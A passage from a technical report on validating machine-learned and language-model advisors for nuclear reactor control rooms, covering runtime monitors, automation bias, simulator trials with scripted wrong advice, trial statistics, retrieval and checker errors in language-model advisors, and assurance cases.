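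Distance scores can have the same weakness. SCOPE measures distance using its network's internal outputs, so if the network has learned to ignore a signal, unusual values of that signal barely change the distance. Measuring distance between the raw readings avoids this, but irrelevant signals then count as much as important ones. The building monitor's conventional checks don't depend on the training data, but someone has to think of each one in advance.

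The hardest errors to catch are wrong answers to ordinary-looking readings. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) found that its uncertainty measure could fail when unknown inputs closely resembled known ones, and added a second detection stage for those inputs. More processing helps only if the readings differ. If an unlisted fault and a letdown line leak produce the same values on all 40 signals, no monitor limited to those signals can tell them apart, and the crew would need another measurement.

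### When withholding advice is unsafe

Withholding doubtful advice is safe only if the crew can diagnose the event without it. Crews who have used the advisor for years may be out of practice, and they may take an empty panel to mean that nothing is wrong. The monitor is also most likely to withhold advice during unusual events, which are the hardest to diagnose unaided.

The earlier comparison of crews with and without the advisor lets us estimate a monitor's effect. With an advisor that was wrong in 2% of events, crews made about 0.014 errors a year. A monitor that withholds half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones would leave the crew without advice in 5.9% of events.

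| Crews' error rate when the monitor withholds advice | Errors per year |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0.011 |
| 5% | 0.015 |

The monitor helps crews who still misdiagnose only 1% of events without advice. If they misdiagnose more than about 3.6% without advice, the monitor does more harm than good, even though it stops half of the advisor's wrong answers. The owner would then do better with fewer false alarms, even if the monitor let more wrong answers through.

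Flagging an answer instead of withholding it keeps the information available, but crews will probably stop paying attention to flags if most are false. A specific reason, such as "expected radiation absent in neighbouring building", is more useful than "low confidence" because it gives the crew something to check. The panel should also distinguish "no abnormal event found" from "advice withheld", so that nobody mistakes a failed check for good news. Owners can keep crews practised at working without the advisor by switching it off in some simulator sessions, including partway through an event. Those sessions would also provide an estimate of the crews' unaided error rate, which had to be assumed in the calculation above.

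## Testing the advisor together with its operators

The calculations so far have used assumed values for how often crews follow wrong advice and how well they diagnose events unaided. Engineers can replace those assumptions with measurements only by watching operators work with and without the advisor. In some experiments, people with an accurate aid did worse than people without one.

### How an accurate advisor can make a crew worse

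A crew has several chances to catch a wrong diagnosis because its members look at the plant separately. Suppose the supervisor and the shift technical advisor would each miss a mistaken letdown line diagnosis 20% of the time. If they form their opinions independently, both miss it 4% of the time. If both read the machine-learned advisor's panel first, and the second person simply agrees with the first, the crew loses an independent check and both miss the mistake 20% of the time.

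Greater accuracy can make this worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on measuring people's reliance on AI, notes that users of an accurate system may accept everything it suggests, and so score well without judging the advice. By the earlier formula, crews misdiagnose about 1.0% of events if the advisor errs in 5% of events and they follow 14% of its wrong answers. They misdiagnose about 1.5% if a better advisor errs in only 2% of events but they have come to follow 60% of its wrong answers.

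Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce events, the students using it missed about 41% of them, while students without an aid missed about 3%. Some students also followed recommendations from the aid that contradicted instruments they knew to be fully reliable.

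Professionals say they are more wary. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which draws on several studies of AI advice, reports that pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly, but also rejected reviewing every recommendation. They can do both only if they have a way to tell which recommendations need review. The same work found that when people were very unsure of a decision, a recommendation alone did little to help them understand the decision, so they had little choice but to rely on the recommendation. Reactor crews would probably rely on an advisor most during unusual events, when it is most likely to be wrong.

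### Integrated system validation

The nuclear industry usually tests people and equipment together through integrated system validation. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes it in NUREG-0711, the guide its staff use to review control-room designs. Operating crews work through simulated events, and evaluators compare their performance with criteria set beforehand. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, liken it to a factory acceptance test that judges the operators' performance instead of the reliability of the hardware or software.

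Under the NRC's guide, a plant modification needs this validation if it may change operators' tasks or make them more demanding. An advisor that names procedures surely meets that condition, even if its owner classes it as unrelated to safety. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) reports that experts at a 2015 workshop recommended validating even changes to systems with no safety role, because such changes can still alter operators' tasks and degrade their performance.

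The NRC expects test crews to be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers, with a realistic spread of age and experience. The owner should not pick its best crews, or anyone who helped to design the system or took part in an earlier evaluation. The evaluators must never have belonged to the design team. Before the tests, crews train until their performance stops changing from one run to the next, but they do not practise the test scenarios.

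A full-scope simulator should reproduce the whole control room, including displays the scenario does not call for, since these can distract or help operators. Lighting, noise and signal delays should match the plant, so the example advisor's answers must take as long to appear on the simulator as they would in the plant.

The sample of test scenarios should cover normal operation, equipment failures and accidents, along with conditions that provoke errors, such as fatigue or a sudden rush of alarms after a quiet spell. The NRC warns against filling it with textbook accidents or events that crews are sure to handle well. As an example of a task that procedures may not fully cover, its guide describes a steam generator tube rupture with failed radiation monitors on the steam side, which matches the example advisor's weakness. The main sign of the rupture is missing, and the slight changes in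 pressure and level could have other causes. Crews find this event hard even without an advisor, so a trial has to show whether the advisor makes it easier or harder.

The guide distinguishes pass/fail measures, which are used to decide whether the design is acceptable, from diagnostic measures, which help explain the result. The table applies the guide's main types of measure to a tube leak, using invented criteria.

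| Type of measure | What evaluators record | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Plant performance | Pressurizer level when the crew isolate the leaking generator | Pass if it stays above a set limit |
| Main tasks | Time to open the right procedure; any wrong isolation | Pass if within ten minutes, with no wrong isolation |
| Handling the displays | Time spent searching the advisor's screens | Diagnostic |
| Situation awareness | Crew members' answers when asked where the leak is | Diagnostic |
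| Workload | Crew members' ratings | Diagnostic |

A criterion can come from an engineering requirement, the performance of one existing system or several earlier ones, or expert judgement. The example advisor needs at least a time limit for isolating the generator, taken from the plant's safety analysis, and a benchmark from crews working without the advisor. Without the benchmark, an advisor that made crews slower could still pass as long as they met the time limit.

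The NRC's guide asks owners to balance the scenarios and their order across crews. Random assignment would remove bias only if there were many crews. Testers can also give away what they expect, and operators who know they are being watched may try harder. A trial could therefore underestimate how readily a tired crew would accept a wrong answer from the advisor. The guide also acknowledges that a simulator does not reproduce the plant's conflict between safety and production. If a crew fails on a pass/fail measure, the owner must resolve the problem before the design is accepted.

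### Testing in stages

An owner who waits for the final validation may discover a bad display only when it is expensive to change. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) proposes a series of validations instead, each with its own objectives, methods and results. The stages below come from that report, and the tests are invented for the example advisor.

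| Stage | A test of the example advisor |
|---|---|
| Concept design | Operators talk through a tube leak using printed mock-ups of the panel |
| Subsystem design | Individual operators use the working panel on a desktop simulator |
| Integrated system | Full crews use it on the full-scope simulator |
| Operation | The owner checks whether crews use it as the earlier tests assumed |

According to the agency's summary, the plan for the control room of South Korea's APR1400 reactor included eight preliminary validations between 1998 and the final validation during construction. A validation is stricter than an ordinary design trial because its criteria are fixed in advance and its evaluators have some independence from the designers. In a design trial, designers may simply compare two layouts to see which works better.

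The published version of the agency's proposal combines the conclusions from each stage of testing rather than the data. An early draft would have combined the data, but outside experts doubted that this was technically sound. Results from ten operators who coped well with a printed mock-up therefore can't be pooled with results from ten crews who coped well on the simulator.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also recommends testing any design change in the next stage, unless the owner can show that performance is insensitive to it or that earlier tests already cover it. Retraining the advisor is a design change, but crews see only its answers. If testers script those answers, the results show how crews respond to a particular display and kind of mistake. Those results should remain useful after retraining if the display stays the same and the new version makes similar mistakes.

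Since October 2025, software of this kind has had its own international standard, IEC 63435. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, published it as IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2025). It covers operator support systems for control-room staff, maintenance engineers and emergency teams, and its examples include fault diagnosis, alarm handling and computer-based procedures. The verification and validation part has four steps:

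- *Task support verification* checks that the system supplies the information operators need for their tasks.
- *Design verification* compares the displays with human-factors guidelines.
- *Preliminary validation* tries the system with people before the design is final.
- *Integrated system validation* tests the complete system with its operators.

The standard also covers accuracy, response time and loss of the support system. The last of these matters for the example advisor because a crew may lose it halfway through an event. The IEC based the standard on principles rather than particular technologies, so it should apply to a neural network as well as to conventional software. It applies to new designs begun after its publication, though owners can use its recommendations when they upgrade existing systems.

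### Experiments in simulated control rooms

A group that includes Maria Chiara Leva, of Technological University Dublin, has run one of the larger experiments on operator support. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, describe how 92 volunteers ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, joined by some staff, and their average age was 25. Each worked alone through three equipment failures. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, and each group after the first had one more aid than the group before:

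1. basic displays, with paper procedures;
2. a filter that removed less important alarms;
3. procedures on the screen;
4. an AI decision-support system.

The third and fourth groups had the same equipment except for the AI, so comparing them isolates its effect. Comparisons among the first three groups show how much an aid's value can depend on the scenario.

In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. Participants had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes, the time a field worker was expected to need to fix the fault. Those with filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors and kept the plant stable for longer than those without, but they chose settings further from the values in the procedure. In the two quieter scenarios, the filter made no significant difference to error rates. Moving the procedures to the screen shortened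 response times in the easiest scenario but did not significantly change the consequences in any scenario.

An owner who tested an aid only in quiet scenarios could therefore conclude that it did nothing. Evaluators should also choose their pass/fail measure beforehand, because in the hard scenario the filter reduced errors but also lowered accuracy. The evidence for the filter is moderately strong at best. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the first two groups, and seven were significant at the 5% level, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The difference in errors, with a p-value of 0.034, is among the weaker of the seven.

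The participants were mostly students working alone, so their error rates don't transfer to licensed crews. The studies' scenarios varied the fault in the plant but not whether the advice was correct. Researchers can recruit professionals for such work. By 2015, Boring and Lau's colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory had run nine simulator studies in which licensed reactor operators tried new digital displays. Cho and Lee's diagnosis display for nuclear operators, described earlier, would be a good candidate for a similar study.

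### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

A trial in which the advisor is always right can't show how often crews follow wrong advice. Waiting for real mistakes is impractical, because an advisor that errs in 2% of events makes about one mistake in 50 scenarios. Researchers therefore replace the advisor with a script that gives wrong advice at points they choose.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 physicians and other senior clinicians with a simulated AI in simulated medical emergencies. Each worked through 12 cases: three with no AI, three in which the AI only organised the information, and six in which it also made recommendations. The AI was right 75% of the time. The researchers told participants that it could make mistakes, but not how often.

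The design is a good model for a control room, except for the error rate. People soon learn to distrust a system that fails on one case in four, but a crew whose advisor has been right for two years will probably be much less suspicious. For the example advisor, testers could give each crew several scenarios with correct advice, followed by a tube leak with a dead exhaust monitor and a panel that wrongly names the letdown line leak. Only the first mistake shows how a trusting crew responds, so each crew supplies one useful observation. The testers would also have to ask each crew not to warn the others.

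*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports measured rates, though from a task very different from control-room work. Tutors and lay participants recruited online made decisions about tutoring, some of them with AI suggestions. When the AI gave only its answer and that answer was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66.0% of the time and lay participants 75.5%, so expertise helped only a little. Even the tutors' rate is far above the 35% at which the example advisor stopped helping crews.

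But a person can be wrong when the AI is wrong without having followed it, because the case may simply be hard. The study therefore included participants who saw no suggestions. They were wrong significantly less often on the same questions, so the bad advice did cause errors, but fewer than the 66% and 75.5% figures imply. A control-room trial needs the same comparison, with some crews facing the dead-monitor leak without the advisor.

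Researchers also disagree about how much reliance is too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support for industrial tasks, gives three definitions of overreliance. Suppose an advisor is right in seven scenarios out of eight, and crews accept 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

| Reliance is excessive if people accept | Result for these crews |
|---|---|
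| more answers than the system gets right | Excessive, just: they accept 91%, and it gets 88% right |
| wrong answers more often than right ones | Not excessive: 60% against 95% |
| wrong answers that replace a correct judgement more often than right answers that replace a mistaken one | Depends on what they would have decided alone |

An owner could therefore report no excessive reliance even when crews followed most of the wrong advice. It is safer to compare the rate at which crews follow wrong advice with the rate above which the advisor does harm.

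Crews can also do more than follow or reject the advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the options of an air traffic controller who receives an AI recommendation: accept it, change it, override it, check with a pilot or supervisor, or temporarily switch off part of the system. At a reactor, a crew that opens the letdown leak procedure and also sends for a water sample has responded much better than a crew that only opens the procedure.

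The evaluators should record how long each crew takes to abandon the wrong diagnosis. As with the advisor's response times, they should report the share of crews who recover by a deadline, such as the time limit for isolating the generator, instead of the average time.

### Whether explanations and confidence displays help

An explanation can help a crew find a mistake, but it can also make the mistake more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?*, some participants saw written reasons for the AI's answer, and others saw the relevant text highlighted. Wrong suggestions misled people with either kind of explanation. Tutors did significantly better than lay participants when both groups saw only the AI's answer, but not when both also saw written reasons. This may mean that plausible reasoning misleads experts almost as easily as anyone else, although the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence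 for that.

For the dead-monitor leak, an accurate explanation would be that the advisor chose the letdown line leak because the level is falling and the exhaust monitor reads normal. The crew can confirm both readings, so they would probably become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. The panel suggested by the hazard analysis also shows missing symptoms, which would give them a reason to doubt the diagnosis. Testers could compare these two panels, along with one that shows only the diagnosis, in the same scenario.

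In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants used an AI's suggestions first without an extra feature and then with one. When the feature was the AI's confidence level, participants followed correct suggestions more often and wrong ones less often. Practice alone probably doesn't explain this, because reliance stayed fairly stable among participants whose extra feature was human feedback.

Confidence levels can help only if they are lower when the advisor is wrong. The example advisor gave a score of 0.81 to a correctly diagnosed tube leak and 0.78 to the mistaken letdown line leak, and no operator could use a gap that small. A trial in which confidence was always lower for wrong diagnoses would make this advisor's display look better than it is, so the script should include mistakes made with high confidence.

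Operators also have to look at the evidence. Cho and Lee's display shows the alternative diagnoses, the reasons and the detailed sensor checks only on request. This keeps the screen simple, but a hurried crew may never open the page that would reveal a wrong diagnosis, so evaluators should record whether crews open it.

### How little ten crews can show

Suppose ten crews face the wrong diagnosis, and all reject it in time. By the zero-failure formula, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

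| Crews tested, none failing | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

When ten crews each run eight scenarios, the 80 results are not independent, because a crew with a bad habit will repeat it. Success in seven easy scenarios is also little evidence of success in the hard one. Eighty clean results therefore don't justify lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4%, as 80 independent results would.

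The uncertainty matters most for the share of wrong answers that crews follow. If two crews out of ten follow the wrong diagnosis, the observed rate is 20%. That is below the example advisor's break-even point of 35%, so the advisor would appear helpful. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so it could also be harmful. If ten crews out of 50 followed the wrong diagnosis, the interval would be about 10% to 34%, with its upper end just below the break-even point. A reactor typically has about six shift crews, so a trial of that size would need crews from eight or nine reactors.

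Measuring the overall benefit directly is impractical. In the earlier example, crews misdiagnosed 1% of events without the advisor and about 0.7% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, testers would need roughly 14,000 runs with the advisor and 14,000 without it. They can learn more from small trials by measuring the time to a correct diagnosis, which varies from run to run, and by comparing each crew's performance with and without the advisor.

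The NRC sets no minimum number of crews in its chapter on validation. It asks owners to document their statistical and logical grounds for concluding that performance will be acceptable, and to allow a margin because performance may vary more in the plant than in the tests. The organisers of the 2015 workshop asked their experts whether inferential statistics, the methods used to generalise from a sample, had any meaning in control-room validation. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded from the workshop that guidance on drawing conclusions from such tests was lacking. Boring and Lau concede that regulators demand conclusive results from methods that may not always provide them.

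Small trials are much better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. If one crew in ten isolates the wrong line because of the advisor's panel, the owner has found a real hazard, and a recording of the run may show how the error happened.

### Losing skills over the years

Crews in a trial have years of practice at diagnosing events themselves. After five years with a good advisor, they may have lost some of that skill, and operators who join later may never acquire it. A week-long trial can't measure either effect, however many crews take part. Training the crews with the advisor beforehand until their performance is steady does not help, because it removes the advisor's novelty without reproducing years of dependence on it.

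Reliance can change much sooner. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* reports that people relied more and more on wrong recommendations with repeated use, even when their sessions were short and spread over a longer period. A reassuring result from a trial in the advisor's first month could therefore no longer hold a year later. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends experimental designs that capture such changes.

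To track crews' skills, the owner needs to measure them before the advisor is installed and repeatedly afterwards. The simulator sessions without the advisor, suggested earlier to keep crews in practice, can provide both sets of measurements, but diagnostic errors are too rare to be a good measure. In the earlier example, the advisor's runtime monitor did more harm than good once crews misdiagnosed more than about 3.6% of events unaided. To detect a rise from 1% to that level, the owner would need about 500 runs before the advisor is installed and 500 after. If six crews each did ten such runs a year, the second 500 alone would take more than eight years.

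The owner could detect a decline much sooner by measuring diagnosis times. Suppose crews take six minutes on average to diagnose a hard scenario, and individual runs typically differ from that by two minutes. About 63 runs before and 63 after would be enough to detect a one-minute slowdown, and the same six crews could complete each group of 63 in roughly a year. The owner would also need diagnosis times from a similar plant without the advisor, since new procedures or staff turnover could slow crews down too.

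IEC 63435 does not cover monitoring human performance during operation. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency treats operation as a stage of validation, but some of its experts worried that this would make it unclear when a system counts as validated. This ambiguity is hard to avoid for skill loss, because the crews who passed the original validation will have changed even if the software has not.

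## Advisors built on large language models

The example advisor can give only 13 answers, so analysts could go through its possible mistakes one by one. They could not do this for a large language model, because nobody can list every sentence it might produce. Suppose the owner adds a language model to the example advisor so that an operator can type a question about the falling pressurizer level and read a few lines of advice. The advice could name the right procedure but give the wrong valve number, or leave out a condition on which a step depends.

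### Why answers vary

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, the network calculates a total z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula like the one behind the example advisor's scores turns the totals into probabilities, and the program usually picks a token at random according to them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …)

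T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the program is choosing between "tube" and "letdown", and the total for "tube" is higher by 2. At T = 1 the program writes "letdown" about 12% of the time, and at T = 0.5 about 2%. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a different word early on can lead to a different procedure.

At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the token with the highest total. This makes answers far more repeatable but no more accurate. If the wrong token, "letdown", has the highest total, every crew that asks the question gets the same wrong answer about the leak. Small differences can remain even at zero, because a shared server may group requests differently from one minute to the next. That changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied tokens has the higher total.

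The temperature setting does not remove variation caused by wording. Two operators rarely phrase a question the same way, and different words give the network a different input. The model can also change. If the owner rents it online, the supplier may replace it without any change to the owner's own software.

### Retrieval, model, checker and crew

Designers usually don't let the model answer from its training alone. The table shows a common arrangement and how each part could fail during a steam generator tube leak.

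| Part | What it does | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finds relevant passages in the plant's procedures | Returns the letdown line procedure, or an old version of the right one |
| Language model | Writes an answer from those passages | Drops a condition or adds a step |
| Checker | Compares the answer with the passages | Passes an accurate summary of the wrong procedure |
| Crew | Decide what to do | Act on a fluent summary without opening the procedure |

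Retrieval often works by matching words. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, used a standard method called BM25, which gives rare words more weight:

weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here N is the number of passages in the library and n is the number that contain the word. Among 1,000 passages, a word found in five has a weight of 5.2, and a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. Their version treats different forms of a word, such as "leak" and "leaking", as unrelated, so a search for "leaking tubes" would give no credit to a passage about a "tube leak". Rewording a question can therefore change which passages the language model receives, and so change the answer. They also gave the model at most 7,000 characters of text and cut off the rest. They were searching textbooks, but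 in a plant procedure the missing text could include a caution.

A checker catches few retrieval errors. Suppose retrieval finds the wrong procedure for 50 questions out of 1,000, and the model misstates the right procedure for 30 others. A good checker might catch 27 of the 30 misstatements but pass all 50 answers based on the wrong procedure, because they summarize that procedure faithfully. Retrieval errors would then cause 50 of the 53 wrong answers that reach the crew. Engineers should therefore test retrieval separately, using questions for which experts have marked the correct step.

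### Tests for free-text answers

Testers should ask each question many times, at the settings the plant will use. If the advisor answers a question wrongly 5% of the time, a single test will probably miss the problem, and it takes 59 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. Those repeats shouldn't count as 59 demands in a reliability claim, just as near-copies of one simulated leak shouldn't count as separate demands.

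Testing an advisor with reworded questions is a form of metamorphic testing. Several operators write the same question in their own words, and testers compare the procedures, steps and limits in the answers, not the style. Some versions should contain a mistake. For example, an operator might type "we have a letdown line leak, which valve do we close first?" when the readings show a tube leak. Even if the advisor gives the correct valve number for a letdown line leak, its answer may help the crew do the wrong thing.

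Testers then split each answer into claims and compare each claim with the procedure step it cites. Suppose a step reads "if level cannot be held above 17%, start a second charging pump", and the answer reads "start a second charging pump to hold level above 17%". A checker that only compares words would probably pass this answer because the pump and the number both match, but the answer has turned a conditional step into an immediate one. Longer answers are more likely to contain such errors. If an answer makes eight claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, it has about a 15% chance of containing at least one mistake.

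Some test questions should have no valid answer. If asked for a limit that appears in no procedure, for example, the advisor should report that the library doesn't contain it. Testers have to mix these with answerable questions, because an advisor that always declined to answer would otherwise pass. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an operator assistant built on GPT-4o that asked for more information when a situation was ambiguous. This is the right behaviour, but the assistant was tested on a single start-up scenario, which is little evidence of how reliably it would ask.

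Outdated procedures need their own test because word matching can barely distinguish them from current ones. Two revisions of a procedure may differ only in one limit, so retrieval ranks them about equally. Ordinary software can remove superseded revisions before the search. Testers can plant an old revision in a copy of the library and see whether its limit appears in any answer. They should also test any model trained on plant documents, because its weights may still encode the old limit after the library is corrected.

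### Scoring the answers

Experts can grade a few hundred answers, but they get tired and sometimes disagree, so two of them should grade each answer separately. For thousands of answers, developers often use a second language model as the scorer. Its own mistakes distort the result. Let c be the share of wrong answers that the scorer rejects and b the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

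true error rate = (share rejected − b) / (c − b)

Suppose 3% of answers are wrong, and the scorer rejects 80% of wrong answers (c) and 5% of correct ones (b). It then rejects 7.25% of all answers, more than twice the true error rate. The formula recovers the 3%, but only if the owner knows b precisely. If b could be anywhere between 4% and 6%, the estimate ranges from 4.3% down to 1.7%. To measure b to within one percentage point, experts would have to grade about 1,800 correct answers.

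A test that finds no errors is also weaker evidence when the scorer misses some. If the scorer catches 80% of wrong answers, 299 passes in a row support an error rate below 1.25%, not the usual 1%. It may catch fewer than 80% of the errors that matter most, since it may miss the same errors as the first model.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

In the largest of the recent experiments on nuclear operations, Hwang and colleagues gave Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, 14 real papers from the fundamentals section of the American reactor operator licensing exam. The papers contained 697 usable questions, each with four options, and the pass mark was 80%. Some versions of the model could search government textbooks. Others had extra training (fine-tuning) on about 3,600 practice questions, with explanations that a stronger model had written after being given the right answers.

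| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no textbooks | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| Original, textbooks cut into equal pieces | 62.3% | 0 of 14 |
| Original, textbooks cut by section | 64.6% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, no textbooks | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, textbooks cut into equal pieces | 79.8% | 8 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, textbooks cut by section | 77.6% | 5 of 14 |

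The best version still got one question in five wrong, although larger commercial models might do much better. The score may also overstate its ability. Hwang and colleagues removed practice questions that matched an exam question word for word, but some exam questions are modified versions of practice questions that they kept. Each search also included the four answer options, one of which was correct. This made retrieval easier than it would be for an operator's question, which comes without options.

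The exam leaves out emergency procedures and plant-specific rules. Every question has a right answer, so the exam can't show whether the model would decline to answer. The scoring counted only the chosen letter, not the reasoning, which is the part a crew would read. The model ran at a temperature of zero, so the results don't show how much its answers would vary at higher temperatures.

Results from grid operation are worse when the model works alone. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a language model that had one attempt to repair each of 39 simulated failures on three small test grids. It removed every voltage and overload problem in only three cases. It reduced the number of problems in 17, but on the largest grid the total fell from 321 to 317. The model was the baseline for GridDebugAgent, which calculates the power flows after each change and tries again.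 An advisor that suggests switching actions should at least calculate how each action would affect the power flows before displaying it.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) evaluates both the answers such systems give and how they reach them. Its pilot, on a 39-bus grid, measures whether a language model that can run grid calculations stops searching too soon and whether it backs its claims with evidence. The paper does not present the pilot as a final ranking of models. Its measures suit a control room because operators cannot tell a lucky guess from a checked answer on the screen.

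Realistic simulation matters as much for language-model advisors as for others. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) proposes language models for emergency decisions in nuclear plants and demonstrates them in a simplified plant built with Pygame, a toolkit for writing video games. Success in that simulation would be very weak evidence that the method would work in a full-scope simulator, let alone a real plant.

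### What AutoGraph and GURU have shown

*AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that navigates control-room screens without a language model. The researchers built a map of selected screens by hand, recording each item's position and the clicks needed to reach it. The program matches a procedure step to an item on the map, then clicks through to the reading.

The study tested AutoGraph on a full-scope simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, using 29 steps, each a check of whether one reading had a stated value. AutoGraph was faster than six graduate students in every scenario, but the comparison did not cover accuracy. The study also reports 100% accuracy at identifying steps that need several clicks, but this follows from the definition of such a step as one whose path on the map has several clicks.

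The links from AutoGraph to fault diagnosis and decision support are proposals. Xiao and colleagues illustrate another link, to the analysis of human error, with one calculation. It gives a 0.82% chance of error for a check on which the students had made two errors. If each student did that check once, the observed rate was one in three. The calculation doesn't validate the method, but the gap doesn't refute it either, because the researchers chose the check for those errors and the students were racing for a prize.

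*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, puts AutoGraph inside a larger system that does use language models. A safety gate estimates the risk of human error and, if the risk is high, requires an operator to approve each suggestion. But one language model writes the code that simulates the operator, and another rates the conditions that cause errors, so the gate depends on the kind of component it is meant to restrain. The rating takes up to 150 seconds, which is more than half the time available if the reactor will trip in four minutes. The experiment involved three graduate students according to the paper's description of the set-up, but six according to its discussion. The results do not include an error rate for the language models.

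GURU, the design by Grosvenor and colleagues discussed under runtime monitoring, gives language models a much smaller role in safety decisions. The models turn a person's request into structured records with units and limits, and help people review evidence. Explicit rules can block an action, and validated physics calculations determine whether it is acceptable.

The best evidence on GURU's language models comes from tests in ParaView, a program for displaying simulation results. A 27-billion-parameter model had three attempts at each of 50 tasks, such as exporting an image. It completed none of the 150 attempts when it received only the goal and the program's current state. A full description of the available commands raised this to 82, and fine-tuning and retrieved instructions raised it to 112, leaving 38 failures. In an earlier test on aircraft simulations, removing the explicit rules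 lowered a measure of mesh quality from 98% to 85%.

For a reactor, the design would test each proposed control action with about 100 physics calculations before allowing it. Grosvenor and colleagues describe this check as a research target. They have validated the underlying reactor calculations against published experiments and built small control and fault-detection prototypes that run on simulated data, but this work does not show how well GURU would advise a crew.

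### When the supplier changes the model

Replacing a language model can take one line of configuration, which the thermal-fluid testbed's developers present as an advantage of their design. This makes software maintenance easier, but test results don't transfer as easily to the new model. Hwang and colleagues found that the original model did better with textbooks cut by section, while the fine-tuned one did better with textbooks cut into equal pieces. Each difference was only about 15 questions out of 697, but both held for the two reactor types. An owner who changes the model may therefore have to redesign and retest the retrieval as well.

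A fair comparison changes only the model. *Grid-Agent* (2025) put six models in turn into the same planning role and measured how many grid problems each resolved completely. An owner should also compare answers question by question. If accuracy on 1,000 questions rises from 95% to 96%, the new model may have corrected 30 answers and introduced 20 new errors, one of which could concern the tube leak.

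An owner can avoid surprise changes by running a frozen copy of an open model on site. Hwang and colleagues ran theirs on a single workstation with no network connection. The owner must also freeze the instructions given to the model, its settings, the document library and the checker, because each can alter an answer. With a rented model, the owner can send the same 150 questions every day at a temperature of zero. If a change alters 2% of answers, this has about a 95% chance of revealing it, provided the answers were stable before. (The assurance case deals with who approves a planned change.)

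### Whether to confine the model to approved text

The most restrictive design gives the advisor a fixed list of answers again. The language model reads the operator's question and returns only the number of a procedure step, and ordinary software displays the approved wording. A library of 3,000 steps gives 3,001 possible answers, counting "no matching step". The advisor can't invent a valve number or drop a condition. It can still choose the wrong step, but engineers can test for that error in much the same way as they test the example advisor's diagnoses. A looser version lets the model rephrase the steps, which makes them easier to read but allows the model to drop conditions again.

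The main objection to confining the model is that crews may need help most when no procedure fits. During a tube leak with a dead exhaust monitor, an unrestricted model might suggest testing the steam generators' water for radioactivity, while a confined one would return "no matching step" or, worse, the letdown procedure. This is a real loss, but there is little evidence that current models would give good advice in such cases. The licensing exam didn't include them, and the model that worked alone on the grid repaired three of 39 failures. Testing is also weakest in these cases, because the checker has no approved step to compare with the answer and experts may disagree about what the crew should have done.

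On this evidence, the confined design is the better choice for a control room. An owner who wants some of the wider help could let the model suggest checks, such as another reading or a water sample, but no actions on the plant. The panel would have to mark these suggestions as coming from outside the procedures. A wrong suggestion would then mainly waste time, which a crew close to a trip may not have. The owner could therefore give this version to the engineers who support the crew and let them decide what to pass on.

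## Building the assurance case and keeping it valid after changes

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Whatever the advisor's design, the case combines test scores, a few proofs, a count of demands handled without failure, and recordings of crews. None of these is enough on its own to decide whether a particular plant should use the advisor.

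### Claims, arguments and evidence

The usual notation has three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a result that someone can check. An argument gives the reason why the evidence supports the claim. For the example advisor, one small piece of the case might be:

- *Claim:* the advisor names the wrong event on fewer than 1.4% of demands at this reactor.
- *Evidence:* it handled 213 simulated demands without naming a wrong event.
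- *Argument:* by the zero-failure rule, 213 clean demands support that limit at 95% confidence, provided that testers drew them in the proportions the plant will face and the simulator behaves like the plant.

A reviewer who trusts the test log can still reject the claim by disputing either condition in the argument. Writing the argument down makes both conditions visible.

An assurance case supports large claims with smaller ones. For its sandbox projects on weld X-rays and radioactive waste, ONR drafted mock cases with three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will continue to meet them. Teams can start from the argument templates for systems with learned components in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), but they still have to find out whether a template's conditions hold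 at their own plant.

### The six stages of AMLAS

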